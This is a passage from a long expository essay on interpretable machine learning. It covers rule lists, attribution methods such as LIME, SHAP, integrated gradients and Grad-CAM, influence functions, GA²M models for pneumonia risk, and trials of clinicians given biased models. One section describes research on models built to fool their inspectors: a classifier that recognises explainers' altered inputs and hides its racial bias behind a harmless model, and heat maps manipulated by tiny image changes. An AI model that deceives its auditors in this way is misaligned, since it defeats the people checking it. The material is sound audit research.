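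Angelino and colleagues report that their lists were about as accurate as COMPAS and as random forests, which combine many decision trees. The comparison with random forests is more impressive, because COMPAS is easy to match. Dressel and Farid (2018) gave 400 online participants short descriptions of real defendants and asked them who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, according to the summary in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Abrahamson had already cited a study in which a model with only four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) did as well as COMPAS.

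The Florida list also shows what people might object to once they can read a model. It predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no prior offences, but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. A defence lawyer could point to this rule in the first line of the list, whereas Loomis had to argue about whether COMPAS did this sort of thing at all.

### Many models, nearly the same accuracy

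Rudin's explanation for why simple models so often do well is the Rashomon set. The name comes from a Japanese film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The set contains every model whose accuracy is close to the best:

Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

Here ε is the loss of accuracy one will accept. If the best model gets 33% of cases wrong and ε is one percentage point, every model with an error of up to 34% belongs to the set. Limited data often can't distinguish between many different models. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably includes some that simpler functions can approximate well, so it is likely to contain a readable model. This is a reason to look for one, but the search may be hard and may fail.

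The same fact is awkward for anyone who receives a prediction. Suppose two models each misjudge 350 of 1,000 defendants, and 300 of these are the same people. Each model then misjudges 50 people whom the other judges correctly, so the models disagree about 100 defendants, or one in ten. Those defendants would have received a different prediction if the agency had picked the other model, and the agency has no reason based on accuracy to prefer either.

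Choosing a readable model doesn't remove this arbitrariness. With a different λ or slightly different data, CORELS might have produced another list. Rudin recognises that a small change can produce a completely different model, but sees this as an advantage because experts can choose one they understand. A defendant may find that less comforting, though she can at least see that the prediction depended on her being 23 and not 24, and ask why the cutoff is there. An agency could also have a person review the cases on which good models disagree.

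### Images, costs and readers

Rule lists need inputs that are meaningful on their own, which single pixels are not. For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network adds up these similarities to reach its answer, so they are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. Rudin says that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes from which her colleagues derived them. A reader can see which parts the network matched, but not why it found them similar, because that still depends on many layers of weights.

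Text is even harder to handle with readable models, because no short list of rules could do what a large language model does. An agency could sometimes use a language model only to extract facts from documents, have people check those facts, and use a scorecard to make the decision. That seems feasible for counting late rent payments, but much less so for judging whether an asylum seeker's story is consistent.

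Readable models can also take a lot of work to build. Finding the best one is a hard computational problem, and many organisations lack analysts who know how to do it. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand. Algorithms can now do much of this work. RiskSLIM, for example, searches for a scorecard with few inputs and whole-number points between −10 and 10. On data about released prisoners, it found one with five conditions about age and past arrests, each worth plus or minus one point. The risk of arrest within three years is 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so a score of 0 means 26.9% and a score of 2 means 73.1%. Rudin thinks the extra effort is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do. Her argument is convincing for a sentencing tool that a whole state will use, but less so for a small council with one analyst.

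Companies have little reason to develop readable models, since it is hard to charge for each use of a formula that fits on a card. Rudin suggests that companies or academics could be paid once to develop a model and then release it to the public.

The Dutch government worried that people would game a published model. Rudin argues that if people can cheat a model, it probably measures the wrong things, because a better score should reflect a real improvement. This argument works for credit, where paying off debts makes someone a safer borrower, but it works poorly for fraud, where a person who learns that the authorities check bank balances may hide the money. In such cases an independent inspector could read the model on the public's behalf. The Hague court's ruling may allow this, because it said that other legal safeguards might compensate for a lack of insight into the model.

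A readable model also helps little if nobody reads it. The Houston district never checked the scores it paid for, and a busy judge might glance at a rule list's prediction and ignore the rules. But not every judge has to read the model, because one lawyer or researcher who finds a bad rule can challenge it on behalf of everyone it affects. That is much harder with a network that has millions of weights.

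Rudin proposes a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Such a law would invite disputes about what "equally well" means and how hard an agency must look for an alternative. Her weaker proposal is to make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That seems the better place for public agencies to start, because it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a figure for each decision. A court could then ask whether the gain in accuracy justifies a model that the person affected can't check. Neither proposal would have been enough in the Dutch case, where the government would also have had to show its model to someone outside government.

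## What do engineers look for in a model, and can they trust their tools?

Engineers want to know whether a model is right for the wrong reason. A model can do well on a benchmark by using a clue that happens to accompany the right answer there, and then fail wherever the clue is missing. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found such a case in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), using PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They tested a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that computes statistics about small patches of an image and weighs them up. The two did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model, according to the paper's preprint.

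Heat maps showed that the network relied on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

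Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them.

The deep network had also learned a shortcut, which was to use the borders added to photographs as a clue that they showed aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so the software filled in the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes the filling was usually plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heat maps by eye, and noticed it only after a program had grouped similar maps. Such shortcuts are still common. A 2026 review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, lists examples from image recognition, medical imaging and large language models, which can rely on patterns in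 the wording of prompts.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest heat map for a neural network uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. In the earlier bank scorecard, the gradient for income is its weight, 0.04, for every applicant. In a network it varies from case to case, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that any smooth function looks almost linear close enough to a single image. They took the gradient of the class score for each pixel, ignored its sign, and kept the largest of the red, green and blue values. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, produces the whole map in one pass.

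These maps contain real information. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 contest, although their network had learned only from labels for whole images. The network got 46.4% of locations wrong, while the winner got 29.9% wrong.

But a gradient only measures the effect of tiny changes. In the bank's two-unit network, both hidden units are off for the applicant with 30,000 euros and three missed payments, so the gradients for both inputs are zero. That would suggest that neither input affected the refusal.

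Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this problem with integrated gradients. Their method compares the input x with a baseline x′, moves from one to the other in a straight line, and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line. The exact attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), so engineers can check whether they have used enough points by comparing their total with this difference.

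For the refused applicant, one possible baseline is a person with 42,500 euros and one missed payment, who passes with a score of 0.2. The first hidden unit is on for the first 80% of the line between them. The income attribution is therefore −12.5 × 0.04 × 0.8, or −0.4, and the attribution for missed payments is 2 × −0.5 × 0.8, or −0.8. Another possible baseline is zero for everything:

| Baseline | Income | Missed payments | Total |
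|---|---|---|---|
| 42,500 euros, one missed payment | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| No income, no missed payments | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the second baseline, both units stay off along the whole path, so the method again assigns no importance to any input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, and for images they use a black one. A black pixel then always gets zero, even if it belongs to a black horse, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

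The method also gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which produced the horse maps, can give different attributions for two such networks if they are wired differently, because it works backwards from the output and divides it among the units in each layer according to how much they contributed to the layer above.

Integrated gradients have helped engineers find bugs. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a target such as a protein, and noticed that several atoms got identical attributions despite having different neighbours. A design flaw had kept the network from properly combining information about atoms with information about their bonds. Another model, which sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, treated the name "charles" as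 a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### Grad-CAM

Pixel maps are often speckled and hard to read. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a method that produces less detailed maps with clearer regions. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector in the last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid, often 14 by 14 cells or smaller, showing where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the "horse" score over each grid to get a weight for that detector. It then adds up the weighted grids, replaces negative totals with zero, and stretches the result over the photograph.

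The weights come from one class's score, so the map for "dog" can differ from the map for "cat" in the same picture. A shorter *Grad-CAM* paper (2016) reports a user study of a version that adds finer detail. Untrained people could use its maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made the same predictions.

### LIME and the huskies

Gradient methods need access to the network's internals. LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only inputs and outputs. It explains an image as follows:

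1. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. It makes many copies in which a random selection of the patches is grey, and runs them through the model.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the original model's output from which patches are visible, and limits how many patches can count.

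Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of its visible patches, π(z) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a horse, 20% with the copyright tag greyed out, 85% with the horse greyed out, and 15% with neither visible. The fitted weights are 0.70 for the tag and 0.05 for the horse.

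LIME can only explain an image classification in terms of patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model classifies a photograph as old because it is sepia-toned, no set of patches will explain the classification.

In the best-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong. The classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten of the students said they trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same pictures, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

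That is a large change, but there was no comparison group that simply looked at the pictures a second time. The shortcut was also extremely easy to see.

A second experiment is closer to the choice an engineer faces between two models. Two classifiers sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One had learned to use details such as the word "Posting" in the header, which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them about atheism. It was more accurate than the other, a cleaned-up version, on test posts from the same source (94.0% to 88.6%), but less accurate on ordinary web pages about religion (57.3% to 69.0%). Most of the online workers who saw explanations from both picked the one that did better on the web pages, although they weren't machine-learning experts. Other workers then improved the worse classifier by deleting words that looked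 irrelevant. Three rounds, each with a new worker, took just under 11 minutes in total.

### Tracing an output to training examples

The tag and the snow came from the training data, so an engineer may want to know which examples taught the model a bad habit. One could remove an example, retrain the model and compare, but doing this for a million examples would take a million training runs. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted influence functions, a tool from the statistics of the 1970s, to estimate the result without retraining:

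change in loss on a test case if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss L measures the model's error, n is the number of training examples, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. H describes how the total loss curves as the weights change. Roughly, a training example matters a lot if it shifts the weights strongly in a direction that affects the loss on the test case.

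In the simplest possible model, the estimate is close to the true value. Suppose the model predicts that everyone earns 40,000 euros, the average income of the 100 people in its training data. One of them earns 90,000 euros. Influence functions estimate that removing this person from the data would lower the prediction by 500 euros, and the true figure is 505.

Koh and Liang also created a fault on purpose. They removed most of the children from a set of hospital records, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model trained on these records made many mistakes about children. For one such mistake, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient, which was much clearer evidence of the fault than the model's weights provided.

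That model was a logistic regression, for which the mathematics works well. In deep networks, H is too large to compute exactly, and the loss has many minima instead of one. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found in 2020 that the estimates were often poor for deeper networks. Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the estimates instead describe how the trained network would change if it were adjusted slightly without the example, rather than retrained from scratch. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied an approximate version to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

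### Do the maps depend on the model?

A heat map can look convincing just because it outlines the object, which an edge detector can do without any access to the model. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in 2018 by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputing the maps. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that describes what the network has learned should change.

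Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the first test. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp pictures by passing back only positive signals, failed. Its pictures barely changed when the upper layers were random, because it had mostly been redrawing the image. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and maps from integrated gradients still looked like the handwritten digit in the input.

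Sundararajan and Taly defended integrated gradients in a note the same year. They argued that maps from trained and random networks looked similar because the comparison ignored the signs of the attributions and counted pixels whose attribution is zero because they match the baseline. When they corrected for both, the maps were uncorrelated. This answers the numerical objection well, but people looking at a heat map don't make those corrections.

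In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the horse study, criticised the test. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and strong signals from the lower layers still tend to come through, so even a good map should change only partly. The usual similarity measures also favour noisy maps, because noise scores as dissimilar to other maps. The test is therefore better at exposing a bad method than at ranking decent ones, and guided backpropagation still looks bad even after these objections are taken into account.

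### Which map should an engineer believe?

Engineers can run several explanation methods on the same model output, but the results often conflict. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what they counted as a disagreement, and turned the answers into measures. One is the share of top features that two methods have in common, and others are based on whether the features have the same order and sign. The researchers applied these measures to six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets of tables, text and images, and found frequent disagreement. When asked how they would resolve such conflicts, many data scientists relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method or the explanation that best matched their intuition.

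The second habit, favoring maps that highlight the expected object, is a poor one for debugging. If one map of a photograph highlighted the horse and another highlighted the corner, an engineer with this habit would throw out the corner map, even though it revealed the problem.

Two methods can sometimes disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, give each input half. In both cases the credits sum to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between the methods is somewhat subjective.

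Defenders of attribution methods have built on this point. Tessa Han and colleagues showed in 2022 that eight common methods all fit a simple function to the model near one case, but use different neighbourhoods and measures of error. No method can be best for every neighbourhood, so an engineer should choose one according to how far the inputs might move in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace disagreements to choices such as the baseline, the path from it, and what counts as a missing feature, and want researchers to report these choices. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2025 that explanations are like statistics. An average and a median can differ without either being wrong, provided people know what each measures.

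This reply seems right as far as it goes. It implies that "which features mattered?" is too vague to have one answer, but someone looking for an unknown fault doesn't yet have a more precise question to ask.

### A model built to fool its inspectors

LIME and Kernel SHAP send a model altered inputs, many of which look nothing like real cases. Dylan Slack and colleagues used this weakness in 2020 to hide a biased model:

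e(x) = b(x) if x looks like real data, and h(x) if it doesn't

One attack on LIME and SHAP combines a biased model, a harmless model, and a classifier that tries to send real inputs to the first and altered inputs to the second. In a test on ProPublica's records of Florida defendants, the biased model predicted reoffending from race alone, while the harmless one used a made-up feature unrelated to race. Every real defendant got the racist prediction, but the altered records LIME generated mostly went to the harmless model, so LIME reported the made-up feature as the main reason. The attack worked less well on SHAP, but it often lowered race in SHAP's ranking too.

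Gradient maps have a similar weakness. In 2019 Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues changed a photograph so slightly that people couldn't see the difference and the network's output stayed almost the same, but the heat map now showed a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

Domen Vreš and Marko Robnik-Šikonja showed in 2021 that Slack's trick is harder to carry out when the tools alter inputs more realistically. The attack matters little to engineers debugging their own model, since they have no reason to deceive themselves and could read the code that switches between b and h. But it is a serious problem for an outside auditor who can only send inputs to the model and must rely on these tools.

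### What attributions can't guarantee

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that some attribution methods can fail even without deliberate manipulation. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. For Shapley values, these properties are called efficiency and additivity. The theorem applies to models from a fairly rich class, such as functions made of many straight pieces, which ReLU networks compute. It also requires that the baseline not lie entirely in the input's immediate neighbourhood.

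Suppose an engineer uses the attributions to decide whether a small rise in income would raise an applicant's score. Under these assumptions, no rule for making that decision is guaranteed to beat random guessing. If a rule correctly identifies 80% of the cases where the score would rise, then for some models it also wrongly predicts a rise in at least 80% of the cases where the score would not.

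If a model's only input is income, and its score is 0.2 at a baseline of 20,000 euros and 0.5 at 50,000, completeness requires the attribution to income at 50,000 to be 0.3, the difference between the two scores. The attribution would be the same whether the score rose, stayed level or fell beyond 50,000.

This is a worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for the networks that people train, but nobody can tell from the attributions alone whether they are reliable for a given network. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that an engineer with a definite question, such as what a slightly higher income would do, can answer it by changing the income and running the model again. Lapuschkin and colleagues did much the same when they moved the copyright tag.

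Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the argument to more kinds of explanation. They start with all the models that a person thinks possible and remove those that would have given a different output or explanation for the case at hand. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the output alone had left open. These are some of their results for data in tables:

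| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose gradient is limited in size and can't change too fast |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | any continuous function | a decision tree of limited depth |

The reason is easiest to see for gradients. If there is no limit on how sharply a model can bend, someone could change its slope at one applicant without changing its predictions for anyone else on file. SHAP uses more of the model, but only its overall average and its predictions for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can give those cases their own tiny branches. Adding any finite number of explanations doesn't help either.

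Günther and colleagues set a high standard, counting only conclusions that are certain. An engineer can work with conclusions that are only likely, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be a useful heuristic in debugging. They add that an explanation would support reliable conclusions about similar cases if the developer supplied a limit on how quickly the model's output or gradient can change.

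### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true explanation for most outputs, which makes it hard to tell whether a strange map reflects a strange model or a bad method. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore used artificial data. They took silhouettes of cartoon birds, removed a part such as the beak or a wing, and recorded how far the model's output fell. The drop was the part's true importance. The original dataset was designed with incomplete birds among the training images, so that a missing wing wouldn't confuse the model just by being unusual. The researchers also turned the birds' outlines into sequences of numbers, and built a table with three features. A similarity of 1 means a perfect match with the true importances:

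| Method | Silhouettes | Sequences | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |

No method did well throughout. Scores on silhouettes varied so much from image to image that the differences between methods mean little. On a second measure, which checks whether important pixels rank above randomly chosen ones, LIME scored 0.93 and the plain gradient scored 0.50, which is no better than chance.

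The plain gradient's near-perfect score on the table is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers defined a feature's true importance as the change in output when the feature drops by one step out of 100, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients compared each case with a baseline of zero, so it measured a different quantity. Kernel SHAP used only 25 samples per image, which may have lowered its score on the silhouettes.

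A 2022 test by Adebayo and colleagues comes closer to what engineers need. They trained models that verifiably relied on a planted clue, then asked whether explanations would reveal it to someone who didn't know what to look for. They tried feature attributions, rankings of influential training examples, and a method based on human concepts. None was effective, least of all when the clue was something like a blurred background, which has no location for a heat map to mark. Feature attributions also wrongly suggested that some models used the clue when they didn't. An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on blur can find out by blurring some sharp photographs and checking whether the labels change.

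## What do doctors need to know about a model's advice?

In the mid-1990s an American research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Another method, which learned readable rules, found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

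Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of low risk when deciding whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients' death rate low.

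The neural networks had almost certainly learned from the same data that asthma lowered risk. The researchers could correct this in several ways, such as removing the asthma input, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had got wrong. Perhaps pregnant women also received prompt treatment, and a network would recommend sending them home too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let them change its weight by hand.

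This reduced accuracy somewhat. On one of the project's datasets, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

More testing on hospital records wouldn't have exposed the problem. As long as hospitals kept sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, few of them would have died, just as the model predicted.

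### Curves in place of weights

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the pneumonia datasets with a generalised additive model, or GAM:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p, and xⱼ is the patient's value for input j. The function fⱼ turns that value into points of risk, and β₀ is a constant. For a yes-or-no outcome, g(p) is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every fⱼ is a straight line. A GAM also allows curves, so very low and very high body temperatures can both add to the risk.

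A shape plot shows each curve, with the input along the bottom and the points of risk up the side. On the plot for age, the contribution is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, reaches zero at 70 and rises to 0.35 at 86. The algorithm builds the curves from small decision trees and repeats this on 100 random samples of the patients. Error bars on the plot show how much the results vary.

The model predicts risk by adding the patient's points to the constant. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death, roughly the average. Being 86 adds 0.35 points and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, so a patient with both who is otherwise average has a total of about −0.85, or a 30% risk. If asthma took off 0.3 points, the model would predict a 24% risk for an asthmatic patient with the same age and fever.

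Some inputs matter in combination, which single curves can't capture. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for pairs of inputs and called the result a GA²M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The algorithm first finds the best model that uses one curve per input. It then ranks all possible pairs of inputs by how well they account for the remaining errors, and keeps as many of the top pairs as improve predictions on held-out patients. The pneumonia data had 46 inputs, which make 1,035 possible pairs, and the model kept ten. Each pair can be drawn as a coloured grid. The grid for age and cancer shows that risk is highest for the youngest patients among those with cancer, but rises with age among the others.

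Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of several models on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, which was to predict whether a patient would be back in hospital within 30 days of leaving:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

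The readable models did as well as the opaque ones here. The table doesn't include a neural network, but in the original project neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so GA²M closed most of that gap.

### Reading and editing the curves

The new model also linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Its plots showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The original researchers had not noticed the last two patterns.

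Caruana and colleagues also found that the plot for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no patients in that range. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0. A hospital that entered a true reading of 80 would have got an answer based on no data for that heart rate.

A clinician can remove a bad term or redraw its curve. The algorithm shifts each curve so that its average contribution over the training patients is zero, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall. If a doctor changed the asthma term in the example from −0.3 to +0.3, the 86-year-old's risk would rise from 24% to 37%.

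Doctors can't tell from the records how many points asthma should add, because the records contain hardly any asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. They have to rely on medical knowledge, and the edited model may look less accurate on the old data because it is safer. If they delete the asthma term and retrain the model instead, related inputs such as wheezing could pick up part of the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves describe correlations and would change if someone added or removed inputs. For example, they suggest that a small jump in risk at age 67 might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, but it could also be an accident of the data.

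The readmission model was also difficult to inspect because it had 4,456 terms, too many to check one by one. Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms for each patient by how much they added to the risk. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of readmission, mainly because of 19 hospital stays in the past year. For another, the top six terms were all drugs, several of them for chemotherapy, which suggested an aggressive cancer. Unlike a post-hoc attribution, these lists are exact, because the model makes its prediction by adding up those numbers. Caruana and colleagues say that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to a patient, but that could still be far more than a doctor can read during a ward round. They also didn't test whether clinicians other than themselves and their medical advisers would notice a dangerous curve.

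### What clinicians ask for

In Stanford's 1981 survey, conducted in the era of MYCIN, doctors wanted explanation more than any other feature. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues asked a small group of clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine what an explanation should contain. They wanted to know which of the patient's details had led to a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgment, especially when the two disagreed. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and for which patients it tended to perform badly. They expected to have to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients.

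Only the first of these requests requires explaining how the model reached its output. A hospital could provide the evidence on certainty and weak spots by testing the model on many patients, even if the model were a completely opaque network.

A shape plot could meet the first request when a model's inputs were blood tests and ages, but not when they were X-rays, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Doctors who read images mostly got heat maps from methods such as Grad-CAM.

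In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, a co-creator of SHAP, used heat maps to examine models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, researchers had often trained these models on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected people from another, so a model could do well by recognising which collection an X-ray came from. DeGrave and colleagues trained models the same way. These were nearly perfect on new X-rays from the same collections but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The heat maps often highlighted the edges of the image or the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. When the researchers had another network alter X-rays of uninfected people to look like those of infected patients, it changed these markers too.

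Heat maps can expose a medical model's shortcut, but DeGrave and colleagues were looking for shortcuts, had many pictures to compare, and could run further experiments to confirm what they saw. A doctor usually has a single patient's heat map and only a few minutes to interpret it.

### A trial with biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps protect doctors from bad advice. Its participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (median age 34) in 13 American states. Each clinician reviewed up to nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary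 disease was a cause.

Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI to establish their baseline. The next six cases came with a model's ratings for the three diseases. A standard model rated three of these cases, and a deliberately biased one rated the other three. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see either the ratings alone (231 people) or the ratings with heat maps (226 people). The ninth case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

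Without any help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The changes from that baseline, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Without heat maps (95% interval) | With heat maps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models did far more harm than the standard model did good. Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but this was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The Hospitalist reported that most of the damage, at least without heat maps, was to specificity (the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear of it), which means that clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses.

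For the model that relied on age, the maps highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, and left the lungs dark. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected people to notice this bias and ignore the model. The students in the husky experiment did better, but they knew some machine learning and the researchers had asked them what the model was using, whereas Jabbour's clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. The clinicians may not have known that a highlighted collarbone meant the rating was worthless, or they may have looked at the rating and skipped the map.

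The trial doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from heat maps, since the top of the interval, 7.2 points, would offset well over half of the harm. The participants were younger than average, took the survey online, and mostly don't read X-rays for a living. Radiologists might have done better. The trial also tested only one kind of explanation, and a sentence such as "this rating is based mainly on the patient's age" would have been much harder to misunderstand. But regulators were counting on ordinary clinicians to catch errors of this kind, and the trial is good evidence that heat maps alone don't let them do so reliably.

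### Explanations in words

Language models can give their reasons in sentences. In a 2025 experiment, Philipp Spitzer and colleagues had about a hundred radiologists diagnose cases with help from a language model. Some saw only its answer, some saw a list of possible diagnoses, and some saw its step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning did best.

A well-written argument for a wrong diagnosis can persuade doctors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. Jabbour and colleagues found a drop of similar size with biased models, although the two studies measured accuracy differently.

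In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a 2026 interview study, 17 of 22 health professionals raised the problem of errors that a system presents with confidence. One consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes are usually detectable, for instance from the uncertainty in their voice, but that if an AI system is confidently wrong, a junior "may not feel able to question it". *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) hypothesized that a live assistant would make doctors more accurate but also lead them to submit more of its wrong diagnoses.

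These studies mostly change the advice and measure the effect on the diagnosis, so it is hard to tell what the explanation contributed. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) is better designed to test this. Clinicians saw the model's suggested insulin dose with reasons that the researchers had scrambled, giving each input another input's contribution, and were not told that the reasons were false. If such an explanation reassures doctors as much as a genuine one, they can't be using its content to check the dose. The test covered only ten cases, so a larger one is needed to settle the question.

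### Aspirin, and the case against explanations

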